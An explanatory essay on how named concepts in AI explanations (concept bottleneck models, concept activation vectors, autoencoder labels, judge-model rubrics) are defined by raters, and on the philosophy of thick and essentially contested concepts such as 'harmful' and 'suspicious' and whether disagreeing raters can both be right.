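# Value-laden and contested concepts in AI explanations used for oversight

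## How a named concept enters an explanation and what changing it does

Concept-based explanation is a family of machine learning methods that explain a model's output using properties with ordinary names, such as "bone spur", "striped" or "toxic". A *concept* is a named property that a system scores and shows as part of its explanation. These methods support oversight by letting people who have to check a system's decisions, or answer for them, read a short list of concepts instead of millions of internal numbers. In some systems, they can also change an entry and see the output change.

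People have to decide which cases a named concept covers. Someone writes instructions, raters (people who assign labels or scores to examples) apply them, and someone decides how to combine differing ratings and where to set the threshold. Together these choices make up the *operational definition*, the rule that determines in practice which cases get the label. Most readers of an explanation will happily let radiologists set the rule for "bone spur". But "attractive", "suspicious" and "harmful" are value-laden concepts, meaning that applying them involves judging something good or bad, acceptable or unacceptable, and whoever set the rule may judge differently from the reader. Both kinds of concept are defined through the same steps, which are easiest to see in a medical example.

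### Concept bottleneck models

An ordinary image classifier goes from pixels to answer with no intermediate step that a person could read. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) returned to an older design that splits the model into two parts. The first part, g, maps an input x to a list of k numbers, c = g(x), with one number for each concept. The second part, f, maps that list to the output, y = f(c). The list is a bottleneck because f receives information about x only through c. Training such a model requires examples labeled with the concepts as well as the final answer.

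Their main example is the grading of knee osteoarthritis. The input x is an X-ray, and the output y is a severity grade on a standard radiological scale that the researchers compressed to four levels. The first part of the model scores ten concepts, including narrowing of the joint space and bone spurs at several places on the joint, and the second part, f, predicts the grade from those scores. Suppose the model gives a high score for a bone spur and predicts a severe grade, but a radiologist sees that the spur is an artefact of the image. She sets that value to "absent" and leaves the other nine alone, and f runs again on the edited list and returns a new grade. Her edit is an *intervention*, a user's change to the value of a concept, after which the system recomputes its output. The first part of the model does not run again, and the model's weights do not change.

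Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist with an oracle that supplied the label recorded in the dataset. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error (root mean square) from above 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade. Even before any correction, the bottleneck models, which predict from a readable list of concepts, were about as accurate as a standard network on this task. No radiologists took part, and the researchers said that a claim about real collaboration would need more careful human studies.

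Named concepts let an overseer check the grounds of a decision as well as the decision itself. She can correct a concept the model got wrong even if she could not judge the final answer. Many people, for example, can tell the colour of a bird's wing but could not name its species. She can also ask how the answer would change if a concept were different. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a black bird with a black beak. Changing its size from "medium" to "large" while holding everything else fixed may change the model's answer from crow to raven.

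An intervention changes a value inside the model, not the knee itself. If swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, correcting the model's value for swelling could improve the predicted grade, even though reducing the swelling would not treat the disease. For an intervention to work as intended, the predicted concept also has to match the property it is named after. Koh and colleagues trained a version of the model with heavy weight on the final grade and little on the concept labels. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the second part of the model had learned to use values that no longer matched their names.

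"True" here means "as recorded in the dataset". Two expert readers graded each X-ray for overall severity, and a third adjudicated certain kinds of discrepancy. Joint space narrowing got a similar double reading, but a single reader judged every other concept, including bone spurs. If a patient never reached a threshold grade in either knee, nobody read the X-rays for these other concepts, and the researchers filled in "absent". A zero for "bone spur" can therefore mean either that a reader found none or that nobody looked. In some newer pipelines, a model labels the images at this step instead of a person. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses a model that views images in grids of 25 and marks a concept as present or absent in each image, for up to 1,000 images per concept.

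### Other routes by which a named concept reaches a reader

Most deployed networks have no bottleneck, so researchers have looked for ways to attach names to a network after training. The standard one is the *concept activation vector*, from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). An analyst who wants to know whether stripes matter to a zebra classifier collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. She runs both sets through the network, records the activations (the internal numbers) at one layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The vector perpendicular to the boundary is the concept activation vector v, which represents "striped". For each zebra photograph, she then computes the dot product of v with the gradient of the network's zebra score. A positive value means that a small step along v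 would raise the score. She reports the share of zebra photographs with a positive value.

The analyst defines the concept entirely by choosing examples. In some of the experiments, 30 images from a search engine were enough. The resulting vector can capture something other than what its name suggests. In one of their own checks, the researchers fitted a vector to images of "CEO" and used it to sort photographs of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, so the vector at least partly represented the look of a suit.

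Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice of examples matters for plain objects. They took 32 concepts, such as "box" and "ceiling", that two public image datasets both label, and fitted a vector for each concept from each dataset. The vectors identified their concepts well within their own dataset, but the average cosine similarity between two vectors with the same name was only 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The datasets contain different scenes (dogs appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other), and many directions can separate the same examples in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the labellers need not have disagreed about what a box is. But a reader who sees only the word "box" cannot tell which direction it refers to. *α-TCAV* (2026) adds that scores from a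 single vector can also vary widely with the sample. Kim and colleagues had proposed refitting the vector some 500 times against fresh random photographs and discarding unstable results. This safeguard catches meaningless concepts but misses stable, narrow ones like the pinstriped CEO. Two people with different examples could also still get different but sound vectors for the same word, a possibility that personalised concept vectors exploit.

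In language models, the same technique yields labelled directions for abstract ideas. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built detectors for "ambition", "envy", "democracy" and "investigation". They wrote a definition of each concept and gave it to two copies of a language model, one to write sentences with the concept and one to write sentences without it. Another prompted model then relabelled every sentence. People labelled at least 360 examples by hand using the same definition, and the researchers revised the prompt until the relabelling model agreed with them more than 90% of the time. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two kinds of sentence from the activations of the model under study. In one training pair, "I aim to reach a million followers this year" counts as ambition and "I need the followers to see this" does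 not. Another reader might count both as ambition, but this disagreement would not affect the detector's measured accuracy, because the test set's labels come from the same definition.

With a *sparse autoencoder*, the name comes last. This tool breaks a model's activations into many thousands of unnamed features. A language model then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short label for it. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, checked such labels on 300 sentences in several languages. Features with labels about content missed the same meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English. They also missed it more often in Cyrillic script than in Latin, although the two Serbian versions were letter-for-letter transliterations. Labels written by people can also be imprecise. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision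 in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found only 235 different labels among 722 features that experts had named by hand, and "plural nouns" covered 101 of those features. Users who steer a model, by strengthening or weakening a feature to change the output, pick the feature by a label that may fit dozens of others.

In the remaining route, a developer writes a *rubric*, a set of criteria for scoring an output, and a language model acting as a *judge model* applies the criteria to a piece of text and returns a verdict or a score for each. This requires no access to the inside of a model. The developer chooses the names and wording of the criteria, but what "relevant" or "harmful" covers in a given case depends on how the judge model applies that wording. Human raters typically check at the end whether the judge model's scores match theirs on a sample.

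### Measuring agreement between raters

The simplest measure of a match is the share of cases on which two raters give the same label. It flatters them, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. *Kappa* corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed share of agreement and p_e for the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

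A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Suppose two raters label 100 images as "attractive" or not, agree on 80, and each say yes half the time. By chance, both would say yes to a quarter of the images and both would say no to another quarter, so p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If they still agree on 80 images but each say yes to 90, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. When a label is rare or very common, a high percentage of agreement can therefore be little or no better than chance.

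*Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) describes kappa and related measures as the usual quality checks in research that treats disagreement as noise, and traces a gradual shift towards treating disagreement as information. Kappa can't be used to decide between the two views, because a value of 0.6 may come from two careless raters who share a definition or from two careful raters who use different ones.

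Judge models often do well on this measure. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which scores undesirable behaviour in chatbots, reports that its judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of labels (kappa 0.71), while the humans agreed with each other on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). But the wording of the criterion matters a good deal. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.85 on whether a response refused and 0.89 on whether it referred the user elsewhere, but only 0.20 on whether it was psychologically well grounded and 0.29 on whether it was relevant. Part of that gap comes from the scales, because the last two criteria were scored from 1 to 5 and plain kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as a complete disagreement. Those two criteria also call for the most judgement.

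When raters disagree, the most common way to combine their answers is a majority vote. This produces a single label, so a 51–49 split and a unanimous vote look the same in the finished dataset. The choice of rule can also change the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a judge model that matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but the majority of experts in only 51%. Voting among models does not guarantee an improvement either. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), the majority vote of three judge models reached a kappa of 0.74 against the human consensus, while the best single model reached 0.75. The jury's agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 across criteria.

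### Label error where nobody's values are at stake

Birds make a useful baseline because few people have a stake in how a wing's colour is labelled. Most work on concept bottleneck models uses CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues assembled it and describe it in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They took its 312 yes-or-no attributes from an online bird identification tool and had crowdworkers apply them. Even for birds, they warned that such labels were more open to "annotation error and user subjectivity" than the species names.

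Each photograph had labels from one crowdworker with no expertise in birds. Some workers marked a belly as red where others chose rufous, a reddish brown. To make the labels consistent, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs carried the label "black wings", every crow got that label. They kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote. Because the vote combines labels from photographs of different birds, it can overrule a worker who described her photograph correctly.

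*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares species-level labels with the labels workers gave to single photographs. The two agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the pairs where the worker was most certain, a little over half of them, raises the figure to about 84%, so hesitant workers explain little of the mismatch. In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the worker saw the attribute but the species label marks it absent. The vote that sets the species label removes differences between sexes and plumages, while pose hides parts that the label still lists as present. Some conflicts are mistakes by workers, who marked tail colours on photographs that show only a head. The 82% is raw agreement, and chance alone would produce a good part of it because most attributes are absent from most birds.

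The mismatch also affects the explanations. From the labels for single photographs alone, the best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained named the right species 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept models exceed 70%. Some of the difference may be real visual detail that yes-or-no labels leave out, but some comes from cues to the species that have nothing to do with the named attribute. To locate the evidence, they built a model in which every concept score depends on one small patch of the image. After training on species-level labels, the decisive patch lay near the right body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the model was scoring bodies, wings and tails largely from the head. After training on single-photograph labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. A user who inspects the wing and corrects "wing colour" in the model trained on species-level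 labels is therefore editing a number that f learned to use as evidence about the head. Saralajew and colleagues inferred this consequence for interventions but did not test it directly.

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested interventions on models trained with damaged labels. They flipped each concept label in CUB with a fixed probability, trained a model on the result, and measured its accuracy before and after a simulated user corrected every concept.

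| Concept labels flipped in training | Species accuracy, no intervention | Species accuracy, every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

At 40% noise, a user who corrects the whole list of concepts still gets a worse result than the clean model gives with no help. Her corrections repair the input to f, but f itself learned from the damaged labels. The harm was also uneven, with about 23% of the concepts losing more accuracy than the average. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts all belonged to that group. Flipping 40% of labels is severe, but 10% noise was already enough to produce a marked drop on CUB. On a second dataset, of animals, 40% noise reduced accuracy from 86.5% to 41.9%, a much smaller fall than on CUB.

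The 99.8% in the top row deserves some suspicion. Park and colleagues followed the earlier set-up, in which every photograph of a species shares one list of concepts, so a fully corrected list identifies the species. Their "clean" labels conflict with individual photographs in about 18% of pairs. Random flips are also a mild model of human error, because they aren't systematic. A worker who calls rufous bellies red will probably do so on every photograph, and a model trained on her labels can learn her usage and score well against it.

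## What makes a concept value-laden or contested

Crowdworkers who disagree about whether a bird's belly is red or rufous could check a colour chart, but no such chart could settle whether a man waiting outside a bank is suspicious. Disagreements over a label can come from four properties of the concept behind it: vagueness, ambiguity, thickness and essential contestedness. People often confuse these properties, but whoever writes the labelling instructions needs to handle each one differently.

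### Vagueness and ambiguity

A word is *vague* when its meaning has a blurred boundary, and *ambiguous* when it has several separate meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) illustrates the difference with "tall" and "harmful". "Tall" picks out a single property, but there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. "Harmful" can mean physically, emotionally or reputationally harmful, so a reader has to choose a meaning. If she chooses emotional harm, she still has to decide how much distress is enough, so "harmful" is vague as well as ambiguous.

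Neither vagueness nor ambiguity has to involve values. "Tall" is vague, but a basketball scout can set a cut-off at 200 cm. The figure is a little arbitrary, but anyone with a tape measure can apply it. "Crane" is ambiguous because it can mean a bird or a machine, and a photo dataset can give each its own label without controversy. A cut-off doesn't resolve ambiguity, though. If one rater takes "harmful" to mean dangerous and another takes it to mean hurtful, they will still label different things under a stricter cut-off.

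### Thick concepts

A *thick concept* both describes and evaluates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses "selfish" as an example. Calling an act selfish normally condemns it, and also says that the person put herself ahead of others. *Thin* concepts such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate with little or no description. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985, said that thick concepts are guided by the world and also guide action. "Suspicious" does both. A guard calls someone suspicious because of something he sees, and then has a reason to keep watching.

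Value-laden concepts include thin concepts as well as thick ones. "Attractive" is towards the thin end, because calling someone attractive praises their looks without describing them.

Thick concepts also appear in technical work. *Making Intelligence* (2022) argues that "intelligence" and "health" are both thick, because health involves both an organism's physical state and how desirable that state is. A bone spur is a physical feature, but the arthritis grade that a model predicts from it is also a judgment about health. This causes little trouble in the clinic, where patients and radiologists agree that arthritis is undesirable. A thick concept leads to disputes over labels only when people disagree about the evaluation or about which cases deserve it.

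### Gallie's essentially contested concepts

Some concepts seem to attract disputes that never end. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, considered words such as "art" and "democracy", whose users go on arguing about the proper use even after someone has pointed out that they use the word differently. He held that such disputes can be genuine. No argument resolves them, yet each side can support its use with respectable reasons and evidence. He set seven conditions, which democracy illustrates:

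1. The concept is appraisive, meaning that it credits something with being a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can rank the parts differently. Some put the majority's power to choose and remove governments first, some put every citizen's equal chance of holding office first, and others put continuous participation first.
4. The achievement is "open". What counts as democratic changes with circumstances, and nobody can say in advance how.
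5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the word, has some grasp of their criteria, and uses the word against them.
6. All parties accept the authority of an original exemplar. For democracy this is a long tradition of demands and revolts against inequality.
7. It is plausible that the continuing competition sustains or improves what the exemplar achieved.

The first five conditions define an essentially contested concept, and the last two justify people in continuing to use it. Gallie linked the third condition to ambiguity and the fourth to vagueness, so an essentially contested concept is both ambiguous and vague. He argued that it must also be appraisive, because the parties have something to fight over when the description of an achievement can persuade people to admire one thing rather than another. When people classify plain facts along several dimensions, he thought it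 would be absurd to insist on one style of description without some special reason based on evidence or method.

In *When I say … essentially contested concept*, Bowker (2026) describes two camps that dispute what "professionalism" requires of doctors. Both trace their view to the physician William Osler. They use the same components but differ in how they weigh autonomy against accountability and self-regulation against public oversight. Bowker concludes that the concept is internally complex rather than ill-defined.

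Gallie raised a serious objection to his own account, which is that the parties to a dispute may be using one word for two concepts. He imagined teams competing to be "the champions" of a bowling game that has no points and no judges. One team cultivates speed and another direction, and each team's supporters insist that their side plays best. A critic can reply that the teams are playing different games, and that the dispute would end if everyone realised this. Gallie answered with his sixth condition, under which the teams are contesting one title if their styles all derive from the same model of how to play. He admitted that this defence is "conditional in the extreme", since the facts may rule it out in a given case, and the contest may not be worth continuing.

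The objection has practical consequences for labelling. If "harmful" covers two concepts, a developer can replace it with "dangerous" and "upsetting", and the argument should stop. But if Gallie is right, people will then argue about which of the new labels should be enough to block a reply. Splitting a label takes little work and is worth trying first, especially because few labels in AI systems have an exemplar that all parties accept. However, a system that makes one decision still has to weigh the new labels against each other, and people who disagreed about the original word will often disagree about the weights.

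### Five labels compared

The four properties come apart in ordinary labels. The table gives a rough placing of five that a system might show to a user.

| Label | Vague | Ambiguous | Thick | Essentially contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "eyeglasses" | slightly | hardly | no | no |
| "tall" | yes | no | no | no |
| "attractive" | yes | somewhat | weakly, since it is mostly evaluation | no |
| "suspicious" | yes | yes, until context settles it | yes | in part |
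| "harmful" | yes | yes | yes | nearly |

"Eyeglasses" has a few unclear cases, such as goggles or glasses pushed up into the hair. One line in the instructions can settle each case, and hardly anyone minds which answer it gives. "Tall" is much vaguer, and the height that counts as tall differs between jockeys and basketball players, but it is no more evaluative than "eyeglasses".

"Attractive" is value-laden but not essentially contested. Two people who find different faces attractive usually accept that their tastes differ. Neither has to defend their use of the word against the other's, which Gallie's fifth condition requires, and they share no exemplar whose authority both accept. The label comes closer to being essentially contested when someone attacks a prevailing standard of beauty and proposes another.

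A "suspicious" man may be one who distrusts others or one whom others distrust. A surveillance operator plainly means the second, but the word is still vague and thick. Police and residents may dispute its use for years. Their dispute doesn't meet Gallie's first condition, which requires the concept to describe a valued achievement, unless that condition also covers what people condemn.

"Harmful" has the same problem with the first condition but otherwise comes close. Severity, likelihood, the number of people affected and their consent all affect whether something is harmful, and people rank these factors differently. New technology keeps producing cases that nobody foresaw, and companies and their critics use the word against each other. It is doubtful whether "harmful" meets the sixth and seventh conditions. By contrast, people agree about many cases of cruelty, even though "cruel" is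 as thick as any of these words.

### Whether instructions can capture a thick concept

A company that wants consistent labels for a thick concept will normally write a guide and hire raters to follow it. The company may expect the raters' own values to make no difference. That expectation rests on an argument with several steps:

1. A thick concept consists of a description plus an attitude of approval or disapproval.
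2. The description alone decides which cases fall under the concept.
3. Someone who knows the description can therefore apply the concept correctly to new cases without understanding the attitude.
4. A labelling guide can state the description.
5. With a good enough guide, then, any careful rater can reproduce the concept, whatever her values.

Philosophers call the first claim *separability*. In *From Thick to Thin*, Elstein and Hurka (2009) name R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn among those who combined it with the second claim. The combination works for some words, such as an abusive word for Germans, which applies to Germans and adds contempt.

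John McDowell attacked the third step. He considered a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue. If the first two steps were right, an outsider could predict how its members would apply the word for that virtue in new cases "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". McDowell thought this impossible and concluded that nobody can disentangle the description from the evaluation. In his view, the outsider must try to understand the admiration but need not share it. Williams likewise saw no reason to expect every thick concept to have a purely descriptive equivalent, and held that anyone who uses such a concept has to grasp its "evaluative point".

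Hilary Putnam's discussion of "cruel", which Elstein and Hurka quote, shows how a descriptive definition can fail. Suppose a guide defines a cruel act as one that causes deep suffering. Surgeons who operated before anaesthesia caused terrible pain, so a rater following the guide would mark their operations as cruel. Someone who deliberately debauches a gifted young person, so that the talent comes to nothing, may cause no obvious pain. The rater would then not mark this as cruel, although Putnam considered it extremely cruel.

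Elstein and Hurka show how to repair the definition. They exclude the surgeons by requiring that a cruel person want the pain for its own sake or be indifferent to it. To include the ruined talent, they replace "pain" with "evil", so that a cruel person brings about something bad for the victim out of desire or indifference. The definition now handles both cases, but "evil" is an evaluative word, so a rater has to judge for herself whether losing a talent is bad for a person.

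This is their general answer to McDowell. They accept his first step, that nobody can find the cases without making evaluations, and reject only the second. On their analysis, a thick concept is still a thin evaluation plus a description, as long as the description can be incomplete or can contain further thin evaluations. The description in "distributively just" is incomplete because the term means that a distribution is good because of some of its features as a distribution, without specifying which. An egalitarian fills the gap with equality and someone else with reward for merit, so the two can disagree while using the same concept. "Courageous" contains a further evaluation, because it involves accepting harm for the sake of goods that outweigh it. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because what they defended was worth more than what they lost, whereas someone who risks death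 to keep a robber from taking a nickel is only foolhardy.

Blackburn also wanted to keep the descriptive and evaluative parts separate so that critics could challenge the evaluation. He argued that men who call grown women "cute" are responding with admiration or desire to an infantile, unthreatening appearance, and that a critic needs to be able to identify that appearance and say it doesn't deserve the response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply for those who think the parts can't be separated. A critic can accept that "cute" has to do with this sort of appearance and deny that it merits admiration in adults, without claiming that the appearance is all the concept describes.

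These philosophers' positions have different implications for labelling guides, although none of them was writing about such guides. On the simple five-step view, someone writing a guide to "suspicious" can keep adding criteria, such as time spent standing still or glances into parked cars, until raters who know nothing about crime reproduce the experts' labels even on unfamiliar footage. On Elstein and Hurka's view she cannot do this, but she can find the points where the guide needs a value judgement and either make those judgements herself or leave them to the raters. Disagreement should then cluster at those points. On McDowell's and Williams's view, she cannot list such points. Raters who have learned the guide without understanding what the concept is for will make mistakes on new cases that she could not have anticipated, so she needs raters who do understand it.

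Elstein and Hurka therefore agree with their opponents that a value-free guide will not reproduce an interesting thick concept on new cases. Putnam's examples make this hard to deny, and it is enough to show that the company's expectation is wrong. A guide can still produce consistent labels if it replaces the concept with a different one. If the person writing it defines "suspicious" as standing in one place for more than ten minutes, her raters may reach a kappa close to 1, but they will be labelling how long people stand still rather than whether they are suspicious.

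A classifier trained on guards' labels could provide a counterexample to McDowell, since it works from pixels and has no view about crime. If it kept matching the guards on new kinds of scene, that would count against him, because it would show that the cases share some non-evaluative pattern. High accuracy on more footage from the same cameras would be much weaker evidence. Language models are a poor test because they have learned from text full of people's praise and blame.

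### Descriptive masquerade

People often use a thick concept as if it were plain description, without noticing the value judgement it carries. *'Just The Facts'* (Bell, 2024) calls this *descriptive masquerade*. Bell's main example is "obesity", which the World Health Organization defines as a body mass index of 30 or more. Anyone can check whether a patient meets that definition, and doctors often treat the word as a neutral medical term. But it also carries associations of weakness and personal failure. Bell cites a study in which obesity specialists associated the condition with being lazy, worthless and stupid. Doctors may also assume, without evidence, that an obese patient eats badly and never exercises, and so misdiagnose her.

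The accuracy of the description helps to shield the evaluation from criticism. If someone objects to the word, its defenders can answer that the patient's index really is 31, which is true but does not show that a high index warrants contempt. Bell objects only to thick concepts whose evaluations do not fit the facts attached to them. Calling someone "courageous" also evaluates them on the basis of a description, but Bell regards that praise as generally deserved.

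Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply the idea to language models. A manager who asks a model for the most qualified candidate may get one name, as if only one answer were correct, although "qualified" could refer to productivity, leadership or getting on with the team. The manager may think he is deferring to an objective assessment when the model has in effect chosen one of these meanings for him.

A numerical concept score can lead to the same mistake. For example, a surveillance system might show an operator "eyeglasses 0.97" and "suspicious 0.83". The two scores have the same format, but the operator can confirm only the first by looking at the image. The second looks like a measurement of suspiciousness, but if the model learned from yes-or-no labels, 0.83 is closer to an estimate of how likely such an image was to get a "yes" in the training data. If someone challenges the score, its defenders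 can point to high accuracy on held-out labels, much as doctors can point to the body mass index.

The number is harmless when its meaning is clear. Unlike the short form, which leaves out the raters, "About 83% of our raters would call this suspicious" shows that the number describes the raters and prompts the operator to ask who they were.

### From background concept to score

Social scientists have a method for keeping track of such choices because they have long had to quantify concepts like democracy. In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier distinguished four levels of measurement. The *background concept* is the range of meanings that people attach to a word. The *systematised concept* is the explicit definition that a particular group of researchers adopts. The *instrument* is the procedure that applies the definition to cases, such as a questionnaire, a set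 of labelling instructions or a rubric. The *score* is the result for a single case. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this kind of measurement theory to research on algorithmic fairness in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), and Wallach and colleagues proposed the four levels for evaluating generative AI in 2025. The operational definition includes both the instrument and the rules that turn its readings into a final label.

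*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that anyone who defines or measures a thick concept builds ethical values into decisions about both its boundaries and how to measure it. For example, a developer who wants to score chatbot replies for harmfulness might have to score one that explains what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous. The background concept of harmfulness doesn't settle the score, because the reply could help a parent keep a child safe or help someone hurt himself, and "harmful" covers injury, distress, damage to reputation and much else.

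The developer makes the largest choice when defining the systematised concept. If a harmful reply is one that raises anyone's risk of injury, the painkiller reply probably qualifies. If a harmful reply has to give real help to someone who means to injure others, it probably doesn't, since the same warning is printed on the packet. A third definition might count a reply as harmful only if its expected damage exceeds its expected benefit, in which case the answer depends partly on how many parents ask. The developer can't choose among these definitions from facts about the reply alone, and has to decide how far to protect people from themselves and whether a benefit to one person can offset an injury to another.

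The developer next creates the measuring instrument, a scale from 1 to 5 with worked examples, and gives it to raters or a judge model. Emergency doctors may score the reply differently from content moderators, and either group may change its scores after seeing the rest of the conversation. Some of these choices are technical, but where the definition leaves room for judgement, the choice of raters also determines whose sense of "serious" the scores reflect.

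Suppose five raters score the reply 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5. The median is 2 and the mean is 2.6. If the developer blocks replies that score 2.5 or more, using the mean would block this one, but using the median would not. Using the highest score would let a single worried rater block it. Whoever sets the rule is deciding how many useful answers to give up to stop one dangerous answer, and the final label shows the reader neither that decision nor the individual scores.

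Defining "bone spur" requires similar choices, but they are easier because radiologists broadly agree about what the label is for and can judge a threshold by how well it serves that purpose. People may disagree about what the label "harmful" is for. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) makes the related criticism that AI researchers increasingly apply metrics suited to the physical world to social matters, such as how a system represents a culture. It recommends using richer methods alongside these simple metrics and developing those methods with the communities concerned.

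Separating the levels helps show what a complaint is about. When Saralajew and colleagues found a model scoring birds' wings largely from their heads, the instrument had failed to measure the concept as defined, and better labels could help. A reader who thinks that information about dangerous doses is not harmful instead rejects the systematised concept, and a more accurate instrument would only more reliably apply a definition she disagrees with. Adcock and Collier judged the validity of a score against the systematised concept and treated disputes about the background concept separately. A developer who reports only that a judge model agrees with trained raters has checked the instrument but has given this reader no reason to accept the definition.

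## Whether two people who label a case differently can both be right

Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, label comments as "offensive" or "not offensive". One comment is an old joke about a Scotsman who halves the cost of his honeymoon by going alone. Ana marks it offensive and Ben doesn't. Whether one of them has made a mistake depends partly on why they differ.

### Five sources of a split label

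The simplest explanation is a slip, such as Ben pressing the wrong key. In that case, he will probably change his label if he sees the joke again next week. Or he may lack context. Ana may know that someone posted the joke under a Scottish couple's wedding photographs, while Ben saw only the text. If their labels match once both have read the whole thread, the missing context explains their disagreement.

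Two people have a *threshold difference* when they rank cases alike but draw the line at different points. Ana and Ben could rank ten jokes by offensiveness in the same order, but Ana might label the top six offensive and Ben only the top three. Their kappa would be 0.44, which looks like poor agreement, although they agree about which of any two jokes is worse.

With a *sense difference*, two people use one word for different properties and so rank cases differently. Ana may call a joke offensive if it demeans a group, and Ben if it is likely to upset the people who read it. Ana would then rank a politely worded joke about a stupid foreigner, posted where no one from that country will see it, as more offensive than a disgusting joke about vomit, and Ben would rank them the other way round. Both kinds of difference can arise without a clash of values. In *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints*,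 students scored the hair visible in photographs of skin lesions. One person can reasonably see "some" hair where another sees "a lot". Students whose scores differed may have had different cut-offs, or some may have gone by the thickness of the hair and others by how much skin it covered.

Finally, Ana and Ben may differ in their values. Both may take "offensive" to mean "demeaning to a group", while Ana thinks any stereotype demeans people and Ben thinks affectionate teasing doesn't. Their rankings will differ here too, so rankings can't distinguish a difference in values from a difference in sense. A better test is to ask about the joke without using the word "offensive". *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) discusses David Chalmers's suggestion that paraphrasing the disputed word resolves a merely verbal dispute but not a substantive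 one. Someone could ask Ana and Ben whether the joke demeans Scots and, separately, whether it is likely to upset readers. If they agree on both answers, they differed only over the word. If they still disagree about whether it demeans Scots, and no further fact about the joke or its readers would change either's mind, they probably differ in values.

These sources of disagreement can combine. Ana may have a low threshold because she thinks leaving up an offensive joke is worse than removing a harmless one, which is a value judgement. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* summarises a taxonomy by Sandri and colleagues that counts ambiguity as noise, along with sloppiness and missing information, and keeps subjectivity separate. But if the instructions didn't define "offensive", neither rater made an error by choosing a meaning.

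### The argument that someone must be mistaken

Many people think that on matters of taste, at least, two people can disagree without either being at fault. Kölbel (2003), in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines this as a situation in which one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. One of his examples is a dispute over whether Matisse is a better artist than Picasso. He then gives a short argument that such disagreements are impossible. Applied to the joke, it runs as follows:

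1. Ana believes that the joke is offensive, and Ben believes that it is not.
2. If the joke is offensive, Ben believes something untrue.
3. If it is not offensive, Ana believes something untrue.
4. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
5. Therefore Ana or Ben has made a mistake.

Nothing here depends on the subject, so the argument applies equally to whether sardines are tasty.

*Realists* hold that there is a fact about whether the joke is offensive, so either Ana or Ben is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. MacFarlane objects in *Relativism and Disagreement* (2006) that if funniness were wholly objective, most people would have to be "humor-blind". Yet people who call a joke funny show none of the caution that colour-blind people show about red and green. Realists also have to explain why people who disagree about the number of chairs in a room count them again, while people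 who disagree about whether sardines taste good usually let the disagreement stand.

Some realists reply by distinguishing a false opinion from a faulty way of reaching one. Crispin Wright, in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (2021), observes that either can occur without the other. So Ana and Ben may both have judged carefully, although one of them believes something false. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* defends a view of this kind about morality. Kölbel finds the position puzzling, because it implies that someone who has all the relevant evidence and reasons flawlessly can still be wrong about which actress is prettier. His objection is convincing for prettiness but weaker against realism about offensiveness, because few raters have all the relevant evidence. A rater who learns the history of a slur may well conclude that her earlier label was wrong.

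### Contextualism

*Contextualists* reject the first step. On their view, Ana believes that the joke is offensive by her standard and Ben believes that it isn't offensive by his. Both can be right, just as "I am a doctor" can be true when one person says it and false when another does.

If Ana and Ben are each only describing their own standard, they no longer disagree. MacFarlane compares them to two people, one of whom says "My name is John" while the other says "My name is not John". Yet Ben can sensibly tell Ana that she is wrong about the joke, which would be odd if she had only described her own standard. Kölbel adds a problem about changing one's mind. Suppose someone believes on Monday that Matisse is better, looks at more paintings, and decides by Wednesday that he isn't. She will now say that her Monday belief was false. But if that belief had been about her preference, it would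 have been true, because she did prefer Matisse on Monday.

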